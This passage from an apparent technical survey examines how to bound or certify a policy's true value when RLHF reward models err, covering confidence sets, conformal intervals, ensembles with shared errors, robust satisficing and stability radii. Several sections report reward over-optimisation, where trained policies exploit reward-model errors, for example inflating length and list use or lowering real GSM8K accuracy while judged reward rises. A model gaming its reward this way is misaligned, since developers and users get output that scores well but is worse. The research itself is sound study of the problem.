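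SignCert-PO finished 39 points ahead of Dr.GRPO on Pythia 1B, mostly because Dr.GRPO collapsed late in training. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1%. A developer who knew when to stop training would gain much less from SignCert-PO. The radius also explains only part of the improvement. Weighting responses by the size of their advantage, without using their distance from the average features, gave 54.3%.

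BSPO performed best on TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed it, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data. It gives the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens, which are those that would be very unlikely in that data. In their own tests, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when responses contained unsupported ones. They argue that uncertainty estimates may also fail on unfamiliar responses.

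SignCert-PO's results on TL;DR with this model also raise doubts about whether signs should be the main target. Increasing q from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the reward model's average accuracy in comparing the policy's responses during training from 67.1% to 71.7%, but the policy's win rate fell from 66.0% to 53.6%.

Ono and colleagues report the largest benefit when preference data are scarce. With 20 times as many comparisons on Pythia 1B, every setting of q did worse than Dr.GRPO, though these were single runs and the reward model had overfitted.

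SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. On Pythia 1B, it beat Dr.GRPO at β = 0.005 and β = 0.01, but at β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed under both methods. Each radius applies to a single update, so it does not limit how far the policy can move over thousands of updates.

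## How the size of the set is chosen

SignCert-PO sets its radius so that a fixed share of responses falls below it, regardless of how accurate the reward model is. This is enough for training, but a certificate requires evidence that r* lies in the set. Nobody observes r*, so that evidence has to come from the comparisons, separate ratings, or another model that stands in for r*.

### Confidence sets from comparisons

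The most complete statistical theory covers a reward that is linear in known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is w* · h(x, y), where h is a fixed vector of d features, and that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. They fit the weights w to n comparisons in the usual way. Let z_i be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison i, and let S be the average of z_i z_iᵀ. With probability at least 1 − α,

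√((w − w*)ᵀ S (w − w*)) ≤ C · √((d + log(1/α)) / (γ²n)).

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences over the training pairs. On the right, C is an unspecified constant and γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), where L is the greatest length of a feature vector and B the greatest length of w*. The weights that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid like AdvPO's, but S is built from feature differences, so features that both responses share add nothing to it.

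The radius depends heavily on γ, the slope of the preference curve at a score difference of LB. When one response is far better, annotators choose it almost every time, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. With 2,048 features, 300,000 comparisons and C = 1, the radius is 0.42 if LB = 1. If LB = 5, the radius is 12.4, which is more than the largest score difference that the assumptions allow.

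Zhu and colleagues then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over this set. They prove that its value falls short of the best policy's by at most the product of a constant, the radius and a coverage factor for the best policy. The comparisons therefore have to cover only what the best policy does.

The bound depends on r* being linear in the chosen features. If it isn't, the radius still shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate, but some of the error remains. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Helping or Herding?* that confidence sets of this kind account for the finite number of comparisons but not for uncertainty about the features, which come from pretraining.

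### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction needs no assumption about the form of the reward. In its simplest version, a developer collects numerical ratings for 99 held-out responses, computes the reward model's error on each and takes the 90th smallest error as the radius. If the next response comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the radius. This holds even for a bad reward model, but the radius will be large.

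*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses a version where the radius varies between responses. The reward model predicts several quantiles of the rating instead of one score. For each held-out response, the researchers count how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to reach the actual rating, always using the narrowest block of gaps. The ranking rule then gives one count for all new responses. The same count produces a wider interval where the quantiles are farther apart.

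The 90% is an average over responses. To get 90% for each response separately, the researchers assume that the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones and that every rating distribution has a single peak. Even then, they prove it only in the limit of unlimited data.

They tested the method on three datasets by measuring prediction quality on the half of the responses with the narrowest intervals. The share of variance explained exceeded the strongest baseline's by 0.016 on HelpSteer, 0.024 on UltraFeedback and 0.030 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it reached 0.985. The intervals therefore help identify reliable scores. These figures do not measure how often the intervals contain the rating, and the experiments do not include policy training, although the abstract mentions less reward hacking.

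One difficulty for a certificate is that its guarantee covers the number an annotator would write down, while most preference datasets contain only choices between responses. Hahami and colleagues point out that comparison data can also harm calibration, because a response that annotators favour 51% of the time can get the same label as one they favour 99% of the time if the data record only which response won. They suggest keeping annotators' confidence and training with a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities.

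Optimisation causes a more serious problem by breaking the assumption of a common distribution. Suppose each response independently has a 5% chance of having a true reward below its interval. Among 16 responses, there is a 56% chance that at least one is overestimated this badly, and best-of-16 sampling tends to pick it. The researchers acknowledge that a severe shift during policy training may make their intervals unreliable.

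Weighted conformal prediction, one of their baselines, corrects for a known shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that are more likely under the new distribution. But the weights soon become very uneven. For best-of-1,000 sampling, 500 ordinary ratings provide about as much information as one rating of a selected response. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) uses conformal prediction earlier, to weight preference data by the reliability of the answers, so it does not provide a radius for the learned reward.

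### Disagreement with a stronger reward model

To estimate reward error, Wang and colleagues draw a small pilot set of prompts, sample responses from the initial policy and score them with both the learned reward model and a gold model. The average l1 distance between the two sets of scores for a prompt gives a first estimate of δ. After scaling to a group of 16 responses, their default δ is 40, which allows an average error of 2.5 per response.

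This takes little compute and requires no theory, but it measures the distance to the gold model rather than to r*, so it misses the gold model's own errors. If both models overrate long answers by the same amount, the pilot will not reveal that error. A developer with access to a better reward model might also train against it instead, unless running it on every sample would take too much compute.

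Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence that small reward models share errors with a larger judge. They evaluated policies with T5-XXL, a model in the 11-billion-parameter class that they had trained on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and with PaLM 2, which had not seen those data. They found more over-optimisation with PaLM 2. A gold model trained on the same preference data as the reward model can therefore make the radius too small.

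Ordinary accuracy tests cannot replace the pilot, because accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. Multiplying every score by ten changes the errors without changing the ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if its scores are too close together. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found reward models in best-of-n experiments that did not follow the expected relation between accuracy and over-optimisation.

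### Errors that ensemble members share

Disagreement within an ensemble is another possible source for the radius. Suppose member i gives a response the score

r_i = r* + b + e_i,

where b is an error that all members share and e_i is the member's own error. Subtracting one member's score from another's leaves e_i − e_j, so b cancels. The spread of the scores contains no information about b, and averaging more members removes only the e_i. If five members score A between 0.9 and 1.1 and its true reward is 0.6, the ensemble looks confident and even its lowest score is 0.3 too high.

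According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a shared error remains exploitable after averaging if it varies between responses to a prompt, but does no harm if it is the same for every response, because then it doesn't affect which response wins.

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much reward models agree. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The smallest averaged 65.8% on the summarisation dataset TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time, and disagreement grew during policy training.

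Some errors are therefore specific to individual models, and ensembles reduce those. In best-of-n sampling on TL;DR, outputs chosen by an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining beat the initial policy's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. Varying the pretraining also made over-optimisation rarer in reinforcement learning.

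The researchers then looked for habits that policies had picked up from the ensembles.

- About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, whether annotators had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they had in common with the original post.
- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them.

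The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so disagreement between them did not signal a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A similar failure occurs on tasks where a program can check the true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), an ensemble of language models judged a policy's solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a guarantee for ensembles, but only if the members' errors are unbiased, and models fine-tuned from the same base may not meet that condition.

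### A radius that grows with drift

A pilot on the initial policy's responses becomes less relevant as training changes the policy. Wang and colleagues therefore increase the radius as the policy's KL divergence from π0 grows, and justify this with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality.

For one prompt, let e(y) = |r̂(y) − r*(y)| be the size of the reward error, and take any λ > 0. The steps are those behind the KL penalty's guarantee, with λ = 1/β and absolute errors in place of overestimates. Because the logarithm is concave,

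λ · E_π[e] − KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π0(y) · exp(λe(y))/π(y)] ≤ log Σ_y π0(y) · exp(λe(y)).

Rearranging,

E_π[e] ≤ [KL(π ‖ π0) + log E_π0[exp(λe)]] / λ.

In the running example, A's score is 0.4 too high and π0 is uniform. The greedy policy has a KL divergence from π0 of log 3, about 1.10, and an average error of 0.4. The bound on this error is 1.25 at λ = 1, 0.45 at λ = 5 and 0.404 at λ = 10. The bound can therefore be very tight, but choosing λ well requires knowing the errors.

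The second term in the bracket, the log exponential moment, depends on r* and is unknown. It does not change as the policy trains, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a constant and set

radius = base + a · KL(π ‖ π0),

where a takes the place of 1/λ. The pilot supplies a starting value for the base. But the pilot measures an average error, and the moment term divided by λ is never smaller than the average. It can be far larger if a few rare responses have large errors.

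Suppose one response in a million from π0 has an error of 10 and the rest have none. A pilot of 1,000 responses has a 99.9% chance of finding no error. If training moves the policy entirely to the response with the error, the KL divergence is 13.8. With λ = 2 and a base of zero, the formula allows an average error of at most 6.9, but the actual average is 10. The missing moment term would have added 3.1.

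Another problem is that the inequality limits the average error only on the responses of π, while Wang and colleagues minimise worst-case regret, which compares π with other policies. A policy that always gives one rare response may be much further from π0 than π is, and a radius based on the drift of π does not cover the errors on that response.

The values used in the experiments were not chosen to give a meaningful certificate. The best run had a = 10, and its gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 32.5. At that point the formula adds about 325 to the radius for drift alone, although the learned reward had risen by only 2.5. The guaranteed bound on regret within a group of 16 responses would be around 300 or more. The growing radius improved training, but it served as an adjustable setting rather than as a certificate.

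### Low error on the data and high regret

Low average error on the training distribution, even if measured exactly, does not guarantee low regret, as Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024. For example, suppose the best response is worth 1 and a bad one, which has probability p in the data, is worth 0. A reward model that scores the bad response 1.1 and everything else correctly has an average error of 1.1p. If p is one in a million, the average error is about one in a million, yet the greedy policy always gives the bad response and has a regret of 1.

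The example requires only that the bad response is rare in the data and that the policy can choose it. If every response had a probability of at least p, an average error of ε would limit the greedy policy's regret to ε/p. A low enough error would then guarantee low regret, but it would have to be small compared with the probability of the rarest response. With 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, some response has a probability below 10^(−660).

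More comparisons do not always help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the reward is linear and annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The greedy policy for the fitted reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons n above one. The policy with the best worst-case value over their confidence set falls short by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. This cautious policy works in this case because the set contains the true reward with high probability.

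The reply is that developers don't let the policy go anywhere it likes. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that a policy's true and learned values differ by at most

√(average of (π/μ)²) · (root-mean-square reward error),

where both averages are over the data distribution μ. The first factor is a gentler relative of the coverage coefficient, which takes the largest ratio instead. For the greedy policy in the running example, the factor is √3, the root-mean-square error is 0.23 and the product is 0.4, which is exactly the loss.

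If μ is the initial policy's distribution and the scores have no ties, best-of-n sampling has a factor of n/√(2n − 1). With a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is 0.15 for n = 4 but 2.2 for n = 1,000. Tang and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 2.2 is useless. The bound holds only if the policy never gives a response the data distribution could not produce. When users' prompts differ from those in the data, a further factor multiplies the error.

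Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the root-mean-square error typically cannot be determined from preference labels, because it compares r̂ with r*. The theorem extends a limit on this error from the data to the policy, but a developer still has to find that limit.

Other researchers change how they train or judge the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives comparisons importance weights to correct for the policy's shift and derives an error bound for the weighted version. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the policy it leads to, instead of by its prediction error. Both address the shift directly, but importance weights cannot supply comparisons of responses that nobody has judged.

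### Assuming a one-sided bound

A lower bound on true reward is at risk only from overestimates, so the assumption about errors can be one-sided. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, start from such an assumption and prove the rest. They study rules for choosing between two medical treatments, where the recorded outcome R may look better than the true benefit R*. Both lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the data come with a known allowance U, which may depend on the patient, the treatment and the outcome, such that

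R* ≥ R − U in every case.

The method replaces the outcome R with a cautious outcome, the larger of R − U and 0. The true benefit is never below the cautious outcome, so a rule's true value is at least its cautious value, which is its value under the cautious outcomes. If the treatments in the data were assigned with known probabilities of at least ε, weighting patients by the inverse of those probabilities gives an unbiased estimate V̂ of the cautious value.

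A PAC-Bayes bound then allows for having only n patients. It applies to randomised rules, which draw a rule from a distribution Q. Let Q0 be a distribution over rules that the researchers fix before seeing the data, and let η be a positive number that they also fix in advance. With probability at least 1 − α, every Q satisfies

true value of Q ≥ V̂(Q) − (2/ε − 1) · [(KL(Q ‖ Q0) + log(1/α))/(ηn) + η/8].

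Bounds of this form also rest on the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. Here the exponential moment concerns sampling error, and it has a known upper bound because the patients are independent and the estimates lie in a fixed range. This upper bound gives the term η/8, so every quantity on the right-hand side can be computed.

In a trial that assigns treatments by coin flip, with a KL divergence of 5 and α = 0.05, the deduction for sampling falls from 0.19 with 1,000 patients and η = 0.25 to 0.019 with 100,000 patients and η = 0.025. The allowance U does not shrink as the number of patients grows. If U is 0.1 for everyone and no outcome is below 0.1, it always lowers the certified value by 0.1. Such a uniform allowance also does not change which rule is best, just as an l∞ ball does not change the greedy policy.

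For a language model, the corresponding allowance would have to hold for every response the trained policy might give. A conformal interval with 90% coverage does not guarantee this, because it can miss the true reward on exactly the responses that training selects. An ensemble's lowest score is still too high when all the members overestimate. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds only an average, and only if the moment term has a known bound. Ishikawa and Tamano's theorem gives a certificate if U is valid, but no way to test whether it is.

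## Guarantees that hold for every size of error

Ishikawa and Tamano's certificate depends on an allowance for error that nobody can check. Guarding against every possible reward function would remove the need to choose an allowance, but it would leave no useful guarantee. With no restriction on the reward, an adversary can make the reward of any response arbitrarily low, so every policy's worst-case value is minus infinity. The worst-case gain over π0 is also minus infinity for every policy except π0 itself, whose gain is always zero, so π0 is the only policy we can certify as no worse than π0.

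Worst-case regret is also infinite when the error can be any size, but we can still find the policy with the lowest regret at each finite radius δ. In a large l1 ball, the adversary raises the reward of the response that the policy gives least often, so the regret is roughly δ times one minus that response's probability. This is lowest when all responses are equally likely, so the regret-robust policy tends to the uniform policy as δ grows, which for a language model means writing random strings of tokens. In the three-response example, the regret-robust policy is already about (0.37, 0.35, 0.29) at δ = 10.

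Limiting the scale of the rewards doesn't help either. If all we know is that every reward lies between 0 and 1, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, and the uniform policy again has the lowest worst-case regret.

A guarantee therefore has to restrict something. The ranking theorem of Wang and colleagues restricts the order of the true rewards but not their size. Another approach leaves the reward unrestricted and lets the bound weaken as the error grows. This approach suits learned rewards, which fit well with what Kurtz and van Parys call wild predictions. These are usually accurate, but their only provable error bounds are too large to be useful.

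### One line per policy

Let e = ‖r* − r̂‖ be the actual size of the reward error, whatever it is. The dual-norm formula gives

⟨π, r*⟩ ≥ ⟨π, r̂⟩ − e · ‖π‖\*.

This bound is the earlier worst-case value with the chosen radius δ replaced by the unknown error e. It holds for every r*, not only those in a particular set. As e grows, each policy's bound falls linearly from its learned value at a rate equal to the policy's dual norm. With the l1 norm, where e is the total error over all responses, the bound is 1.0 − e for the greedy policy, 0.9 − 0.5e for the even split and about 0.67 − 0.33e for the uniform policy.

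### Robust satisficing

To choose between such lines without a radius, Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the decision-maker for a target τ. Satisficing means aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best possible one. For rewards, their problem is to find the policy with the smallest rate k such that

⟨π, r⟩ ≥ τ − k · ‖r − r̂‖ for every reward function r.

They call the smallest such k the fragility of the policy. We can work it out in three steps.

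1. Setting r = r̂ gives ⟨π, r̂⟩ ≥ τ. The policy has to meet the target if the learned rewards are right.

2. An error of size e in the worst direction lowers the policy's value to ⟨π, r̂⟩ − e‖π‖\*. This has to stay at or above τ − ke for every e. Dividing by e and letting e grow gives k ≥ ‖π‖\*.

3. If the policy meets the target under r̂ and k = ‖π‖\*, the line above shows that the condition holds for every r.

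The fragility of a policy that meets the target is therefore its dual norm. A policy that misses the target has infinite fragility, the same convention that *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) uses for its learning algorithm.

With the l1 norm, robust satisficing picks the policy with the smallest largest probability among those whose learned value reaches τ. In the three-response example:

| Target τ | Policy | Rate k | Bound at e = 0.4 | Bound at e = 1 | Bound at e = 2 |
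|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.20 | −0.55 |
| 0.90 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.80 | (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

Lowering the target from 0.95 to 0.9 reduces k by 0.25, but lowering it further to 0.8 reduces k by only 0.07. A developer therefore has a good reason to stop at 0.9, even without an estimate of e.

The same method works for the gain over π0, with π − π0 in place of π. If π0 is uniform and the target is a gain of 0.2, the best policy is about (0.58, 0.33, 0.08), with k = 0.25. In the earlier case where A's score is 0.4 too high, the bound is 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, which equals this policy's true gain.

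Long and colleagues argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius because it is in the same units as the objective. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) adds that an uncertainty set may have to be unnecessarily large to contain the distribution the decision will face. A robust constraint allows no shortfall inside the set and any shortfall outside it, whereas satisficing accepts a small shortfall for small errors to limit the shortfall for large ones.

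### When a target amounts to a radius

Kurtz and van Parys are more skeptical of satisficing. They prove that, under convexity and some technical conditions, at least one optimal satisficing decision is also the best worst-case decision for some radius. In that case, setting the target is just an indirect way of choosing the radius.

The three-response example follows this pattern. For targets between 0.9 and 1, each increase of 0.1 in the largest probability raises learned value by 0.02. At δ = 0.2, this gain is exactly offset in the worst case, so all the satisficing policies in this range tie for the highest worst-case value. For targets between 0.67 and 0.9, the same tie occurs at δ = 1.4. Choosing a target therefore selects among policies that tie on worst-case value, all of which belong to the robust family.

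In other problems, robust optimisation and satisficing can give different solutions. Long and colleagues describe a retailer who can stock several locations in advance or pay twice as much for emergency deliveries. If the uncertainty set puts a low enough limit on total demand, the robust solution is to order nothing, because the worst-case demand always appears where there is no stock. Satisficing orders some stock for any positive target cost up to the cost of stocking every location fully. The theorem of Kurtz and van Parys does not apply here because it requires a cost that is concave in the uncertain quantity. The emergency cost is convex, since it is zero until demand exceeds the stock and then rises at a constant rate. A policy's value is linear in the rewards, which meets the requirement, so the theorem is relevant to reward error.

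Convexity can still fail if the developer has only a few policies to choose from. Kurtz and van Parys give an example with three decisions, two uncertain costs and errors measured by the l2 norm:

| Decision | Predicted cost | Worst-case cost at error e |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2e |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 + e |
| (0.5, 1.7) | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.77e |

The first decision has the lowest worst-case cost for errors up to 1, and the second has the lowest for larger errors. But if the target cost is 0.5, the second decision misses it, and the third has a lower rate than the first. Satisficing therefore chooses the third decision, even though it is not robustly optimal at any radius.

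A developer choosing between three saved versions of a language model could be in this position. Choosing at random between the first two decisions, with equal probability, would solve the problem because it gives (0.5, 1), which also meets the target and has a rate of only 1.12.

This equivalence makes reports of better performance harder to interpret. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2022), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, cite experiments in which satisficing generally beat robust optimisation in prediction tasks, with both tuned by cross-validation. Where the two methods produce the same family of solutions, such a difference can come only from which solution the tuning selects.

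### Full protection near the prediction

Ben-Tal and his co-authors proposed an intermediate approach, globalised robust optimisation, which uses two sets. The constraints must hold for a normal range of the uncertain quantities, but some violation is allowed in the outer set (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023, *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization*). According to *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (2020), the outer set contains everything physically possible, and an earlier name for the approach was the comprehensive robust counterpart.

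For rewards, let U be the inner set and let the outer set contain every reward function. The guarantee is then

⟨π, r*⟩ ≥ V − k · (distance from r* to U),

where V is the policy's worst-case value over U. By the dual-norm formula, k = ‖π‖\* is always enough. If U contains only r̂, and V can be any target the policy meets, we are back at robust satisficing. Ramachandra and colleagues note that satisficing with a single data sample is a case of one of Ben-Tal's models.

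If U is a norm ball around r̂, this guarantee adds nothing to the policy's own line, which is at least as high for every error. It is more useful when U has another shape. In the ensemble of two reward models that score A and B at (1.0, 0.4) and (0.4, 1.0), the even split earns 0.7 under every weighted average of the two. That certificate does not cover an error shared by both models, but the globalised version does, with a bound of 0.7 minus half the l1 distance from r* to the nearest weighted average. If the true rewards of both responses are 0.3 below some weighted average of the models' scores, that distance is 0.6 and the bound is 0.4, which is the policy's true value.

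For distributions, *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (Li and Xing, 2022) builds the inner set from data and controls the degree of caution through the expected distance from that set.

### Comparison with a developer who knows the error

Kurtz and van Parys propose a different criterion, globalised adversarial regret optimisation (GARO). Let V\*(e) be the highest worst-case value that any policy can reach when the error is at most e. A developer who knew e in advance could guarantee V\*(e). GARO finds the policy and the smallest number α for which

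V\*(e) − (⟨π, r̂⟩ − e‖π‖\*) ≤ α · φ(e) for every e in a chosen range.

The left-hand side is the adversarial regret, the guaranteed value that a policy loses because the developer did not know e. The function φ limits how much this loss may increase as the error grows.

In the three-response example, V\*(e) is 1 − e up to e = 0.2, then 0.9 − 0.5e up to e = 1.4. Suppose the error is between 0 and 1, and set φ = 1. Since V\* is convex and each policy's bound is a straight line, the gap between V\* and the bound is largest at one end of the range. The greedy policy is best at e = 0 but falls 0.4 short at e = 1. The even split falls 0.1 short at e = 0 and is best at e = 1. GARO chooses (0.6, 0.4, 0), which is never more than 0.08 short.

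This result depends on e being at most 1. If e can be arbitrarily large and φ is constant, only the uniform policy keeps the loss bounded, and it gives up 0.33 when the learned rewards are right. Letting the permitted loss grow with e, for instance with φ(e) = 1 + e, avoids this restriction to the uniform policy. The solution is then about (0.47, 0.47, 0.06) with α = 0.14, and its guarantee holds for every size of error.

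Kurtz and van Parys also use a relative version, which limits the loss to a fraction of the best worst-case cost. In one statistical setting, it recovers Lepskii's classical result that an estimator designed without knowing how difficult the problem is can have an error bound about twice that of an estimator designed with that knowledge. The relative version is less suitable for learned rewards because they have no fixed zero point, which makes a fraction of their value meaningless.

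GARO adds a limit on how much better a well-informed competitor could have done, but it does not improve the bound on any particular policy's true value. At e = 0.4, for example, V\*(e) − α guarantees 0.62 for the policy (0.6, 0.4, 0), whereas the policy's own line guarantees 0.68.

The researchers tested their method on a purchasing problem with 50 items of uncertain cost. They first looked at ordinary robust optimisation and found that the radii with good average and worst-case results were at most about an eighth of the radius that contained 99% of the training data. Uncertainty sets that small contained none of the training or test cost vectors, so their guarantees applied to none of the test cases.

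This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the guarantees concerned individual cost vectors, which are widely scattered in 50 dimensions. The average of 4,000 observations is much closer to the true average, so a guarantee about expected cost could hold with a far smaller radius. Still, the result shows that the best-performing radius may be a poor guide to the size of the error, as we saw with radii that researchers tuned during policy training.

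On normally distributed costs, GARO gave tighter guarantees than satisficing and robust optimisation over nearly the whole range of test cases. It took about six seconds per problem, while the other methods took about one second or less. On heavy-tailed costs, some settings did well on average but did worse in the worst case than most of the alternatives.

### Penalties instead of limits

A penalised adversary also produces bounds without a radius. The effective reward r̃ that Hahami and colleagues derive satisfies

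E_Q[r] ≥ r̃ − β · KL(Q ‖ p)

for every distribution of scores Q. This has the form of a satisficing guarantee with target r̃ and rate β. Take the response that eight of ten reward models score at 1 and two at −1, with a mean of 0.6. A target of 0.18 has a rate of 1, and a target of 0.5 has a rate of about 3.6. A target of −1 has a rate of zero, because no reweighting of the ten scores can average less than −1.

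However, the bound is uninformative for many distributions. For example, if the response's true score is −2, which no member gave, the KL divergence is infinite and the right-hand side is minus infinity. Long and colleagues criticise the whole family of distances that includes the KL divergence for the same reason.

The Wasserstein distance avoids this. The average distance from the ten scores to −2 is 2.6, and the mean score minus 2.6 is −2, so the bound is exact.

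*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2018) gives the best-known certificate of this type in machine learning. An adversary changes a network's inputs, with a penalty of λ times the squared distance it moves them. Training minimises the average penalised loss, and the resulting average gives a bound on the expected loss at every Wasserstein distance from the data, up to a sampling error. For smooth losses, a large enough λ makes the adversary's problem easy to solve, but a large λ also makes the adversary weak.

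With rewards in place of inputs, we can solve the adversary's problem exactly. The lowest value of ⟨π, r⟩ + λ‖r − r̂‖² is ⟨π, r̂⟩ − ‖π‖\*²/(4λ), so

⟨π, r*⟩ ≥ ⟨π, r̂⟩ − ‖π‖\*²/(4λ) − λe² for every error e.

For the even split and λ = 0.625, the bound is 0.8 − 0.625e². It matches the policy's straight line at e = 0.4, where both give 0.7, and is lower everywhere else. At e = 1 it gives 0.18, while the line gives 0.4. For a fixed policy, the squared penalty can therefore only weaken the guarantee.

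Ramachandra and colleagues allow the shortfall to grow with a power of the distance, which changes the policy that satisficing selects. If the shortfall grows with the square of the distance, the smallest rate for a policy is ‖π‖\*²/(4 × surplus), where the surplus is the amount by which the policy's learned value exceeds the target. For a target of 0.8, the best policy is then the even split, with a surplus of 0.1, instead of (0.43, 0.43, 0.14), which has no surplus.

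### How much error a policy survives

We can also read each line in the other direction. For a required value V, the policy still delivers V as long as the error is at most

(⟨π, r̂⟩ − V) / ‖π‖\*.

This is a stability radius, which in control theory means the size of the smallest disturbance that makes a stable system unstable. SignCert-PO uses another, the radius at which an advantage changes sign. The calculation produces the stability radius, so nobody has to choose it beforehand.

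If V = 0.7, the greedy policy tolerates a total error of 0.3 and the even split tolerates 0.4. Choosing the policy with the largest stability radius reverses ordinary robust optimisation, because the developer fixes the guaranteed value and maximises the size of the uncertainty set. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this approach to Jaillet and co-authors.

The most natural requirement in RLHF is that training should not make the model worse. For a uniform π0, the radii are:

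| Policy | Learned gain over π0 | Largest change in a probability | Error survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Even split (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

No policy can tolerate a reward error larger than 0.8. Lowering A's reward by 0.2 and raising C's by 0.6 makes all three responses worth 0.8, so no policy is better than π0. In general, the limit is the distance from r̂ to the nearest reward function that scores every response equally. For a short list of responses, a developer can compute this limit before any training and consider whether an error of that size is plausible.

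A stability radius assumes that errors point in the worst direction, so a policy often survives much larger errors. Ramachandra and colleagues examine independent errors between −1 and 1 with mean zero. Suppose there are 100 of them, each with a variance of 0.5, and the uncertainty set limits their total size to 30. By their result, the true errors lie in this set with a probability of at most 1.8%. Yet by a result they cite from Bertsimas and Sim, a linear objective is at least as good as its worst case over the set with a probability of more than 98.9%. The certificate's bound almost always holds even though the errors almost always fall outside the set, because independent errors mostly cancel. This does not extend to a trained policy, because training steers it towards overestimated rewards.

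### Whether such a bound certifies anything

An obvious objection is that these bounds provide no evidence about the true reward. A reward model that assigned scores at random would also have a line for every policy, with the same slopes. Without a value for e, the developer cannot say that the trained model is better than π0, or even that its true value is above any given number.

One reply is that comparing policies takes much less knowledge than certifying one. The even split has the best worst case for every radius from 0.2 to 1.4. A developer who is confident only that the total error lies in that range can therefore choose the even split, although its guarantee falls from 0.8 to 0.2 as the radius grows. An analysis at one fixed radius would give a single number and would not show that the same choice is best across the whole range.

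Another reply is that people can judge the error later and need not agree on it. Someone who believes that e is at most 0.4 with 90% probability and at most 1 with 99% probability can conclude that the even split is worth at least 0.7 with 90% probability and at least 0.4 with 99% probability. Kurtz and van Parys point out that some safety regulators want results at several probability levels, which a guarantee for one radius cannot provide. Long and colleagues prove a probability bound of this kind for every error size at once when the data are independent samples from the true distribution, but comparisons between responses do not supply such samples of r*.

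Measuring the error afterwards is also of limited help. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) relates the actual shortfall to the deviation between forecast and outcome, which requires an observable outcome. In RLHF, however, the l1 error sums over all possible responses, including those nobody has read. If a developer can obtain trustworthy ratings of the trained policy's own responses, their average directly estimates the policy's true value. With 1,000 independent ratings between 0 and 1, this estimate is accurate to about 0.03 and needs no reward model or bound. The bound is then useful mainly for policies that nobody has yet trained or sampled.

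Little of the guarantee may remain when researchers put a number on the error. With Wang and colleagues' default radius, even a policy that gives all 16 responses in a group equally often would lose 2.5 in the worst case, about as much as the learned gain of their best training run at its peak.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) also raise a philosophical objection in *Tough enough?*, which discusses satisficing as a rule for policy decisions under deep uncertainty, where nobody can assign reliable probabilities. They worry that a measure of robustness may itself amount to a probability measure, which is supposed to be unavailable under deep uncertainty, though they suggest this worry may be answerable. They also ask why a decision-maker should settle for a good enough option instead of choosing the most robust one, and find some support for satisficing in arguments for approval voting, where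 voters mark every acceptable candidate.

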